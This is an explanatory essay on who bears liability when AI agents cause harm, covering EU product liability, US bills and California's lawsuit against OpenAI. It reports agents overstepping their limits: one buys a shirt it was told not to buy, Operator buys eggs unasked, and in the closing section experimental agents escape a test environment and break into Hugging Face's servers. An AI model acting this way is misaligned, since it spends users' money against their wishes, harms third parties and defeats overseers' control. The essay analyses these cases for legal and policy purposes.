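Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted an access token that the user approved weeks earlier and that still allows purchases.

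A better system would link each payment to a specific task and its limits, check those limits before every action, and reveal any later changes to the records. Payment mandates are a step towards this. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep records in real time, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

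Even a perfect chain would only establish what happened. When Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without asking him, the main facts were not in dispute, but deciding whether Fowler, the agent's maker or the shop should bear the $31.43 still required a rule for allocating losses. A log showing that the agent had a 0.029% chance of making that mistake would not supply that rule.

### European product liability

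Product liability offers such a rule for some harms. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including cloud software, and holds manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

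However, the directive covers only death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a household that lost $500 to the wrong seller would have no claim under it. A patient who fell ill because an agent moved a medication reminder to the wrong date might have a claim.

That patient would still have to prove a defect. One harmful random action may not be enough if the agent is as safe overall as people can expect. A court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that no scientific knowledge available at the time could have revealed the defect. A manufacturer that had measured the agent's error rate would find this defence hard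 to use.

In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held under the previous directive that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator from a group with an abnormal risk of failure could count as defective, even if nobody had shown a fault in that particular device. A similar rule for agents would treat the lucky and unlucky designers' products alike. However, the court relied on how vulnerable the patients were, and a grocery shopper is in far less danger.

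The EU also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have renewed calls for such rules.

### Proposals for developer liability

Several American proposals would make it easier to hold developers liable, differing mainly in what the victim would have to prove. A Senate discussion draft described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model state bill under which victims of catastrophic harm from the most advanced models would not have to prove negligence or a defect. In its summary of the bill, the institute compares developing such models to blasting or storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with safeguards,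 and argues that victims can't prove what happened inside a company's laboratory.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Three members of the House of Representatives released the draft on 2 December 2026. Such a rule would protect people who never agreed to the risk, and developers could not defend themselves by saying they had not chosen the action. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

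### California's suit against OpenAI

A case now before a California court concerns harm to a company that had not agreed to the risk. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

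California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The suit claims that this made the company a public nuisance and asks the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any resulting profits. It also alleges unfair competition and seeks $2,500 for each proven violation, according to *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (EconoTimes, 2026). The total would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. It would be $44 million if all 17,600 actions counted, but about $200,000 if only the alleged escapes did. The complaint alleges roughly 80 escapes, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks,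 Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026).

Bonta does not need to show that OpenAI chose the attack. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that he calls it the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. This is a claim about foreseeability and care. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. The reply could help OpenAI if it shows that the company's precautions matched those of other careful developers. But if every laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The court has not yet ruled.
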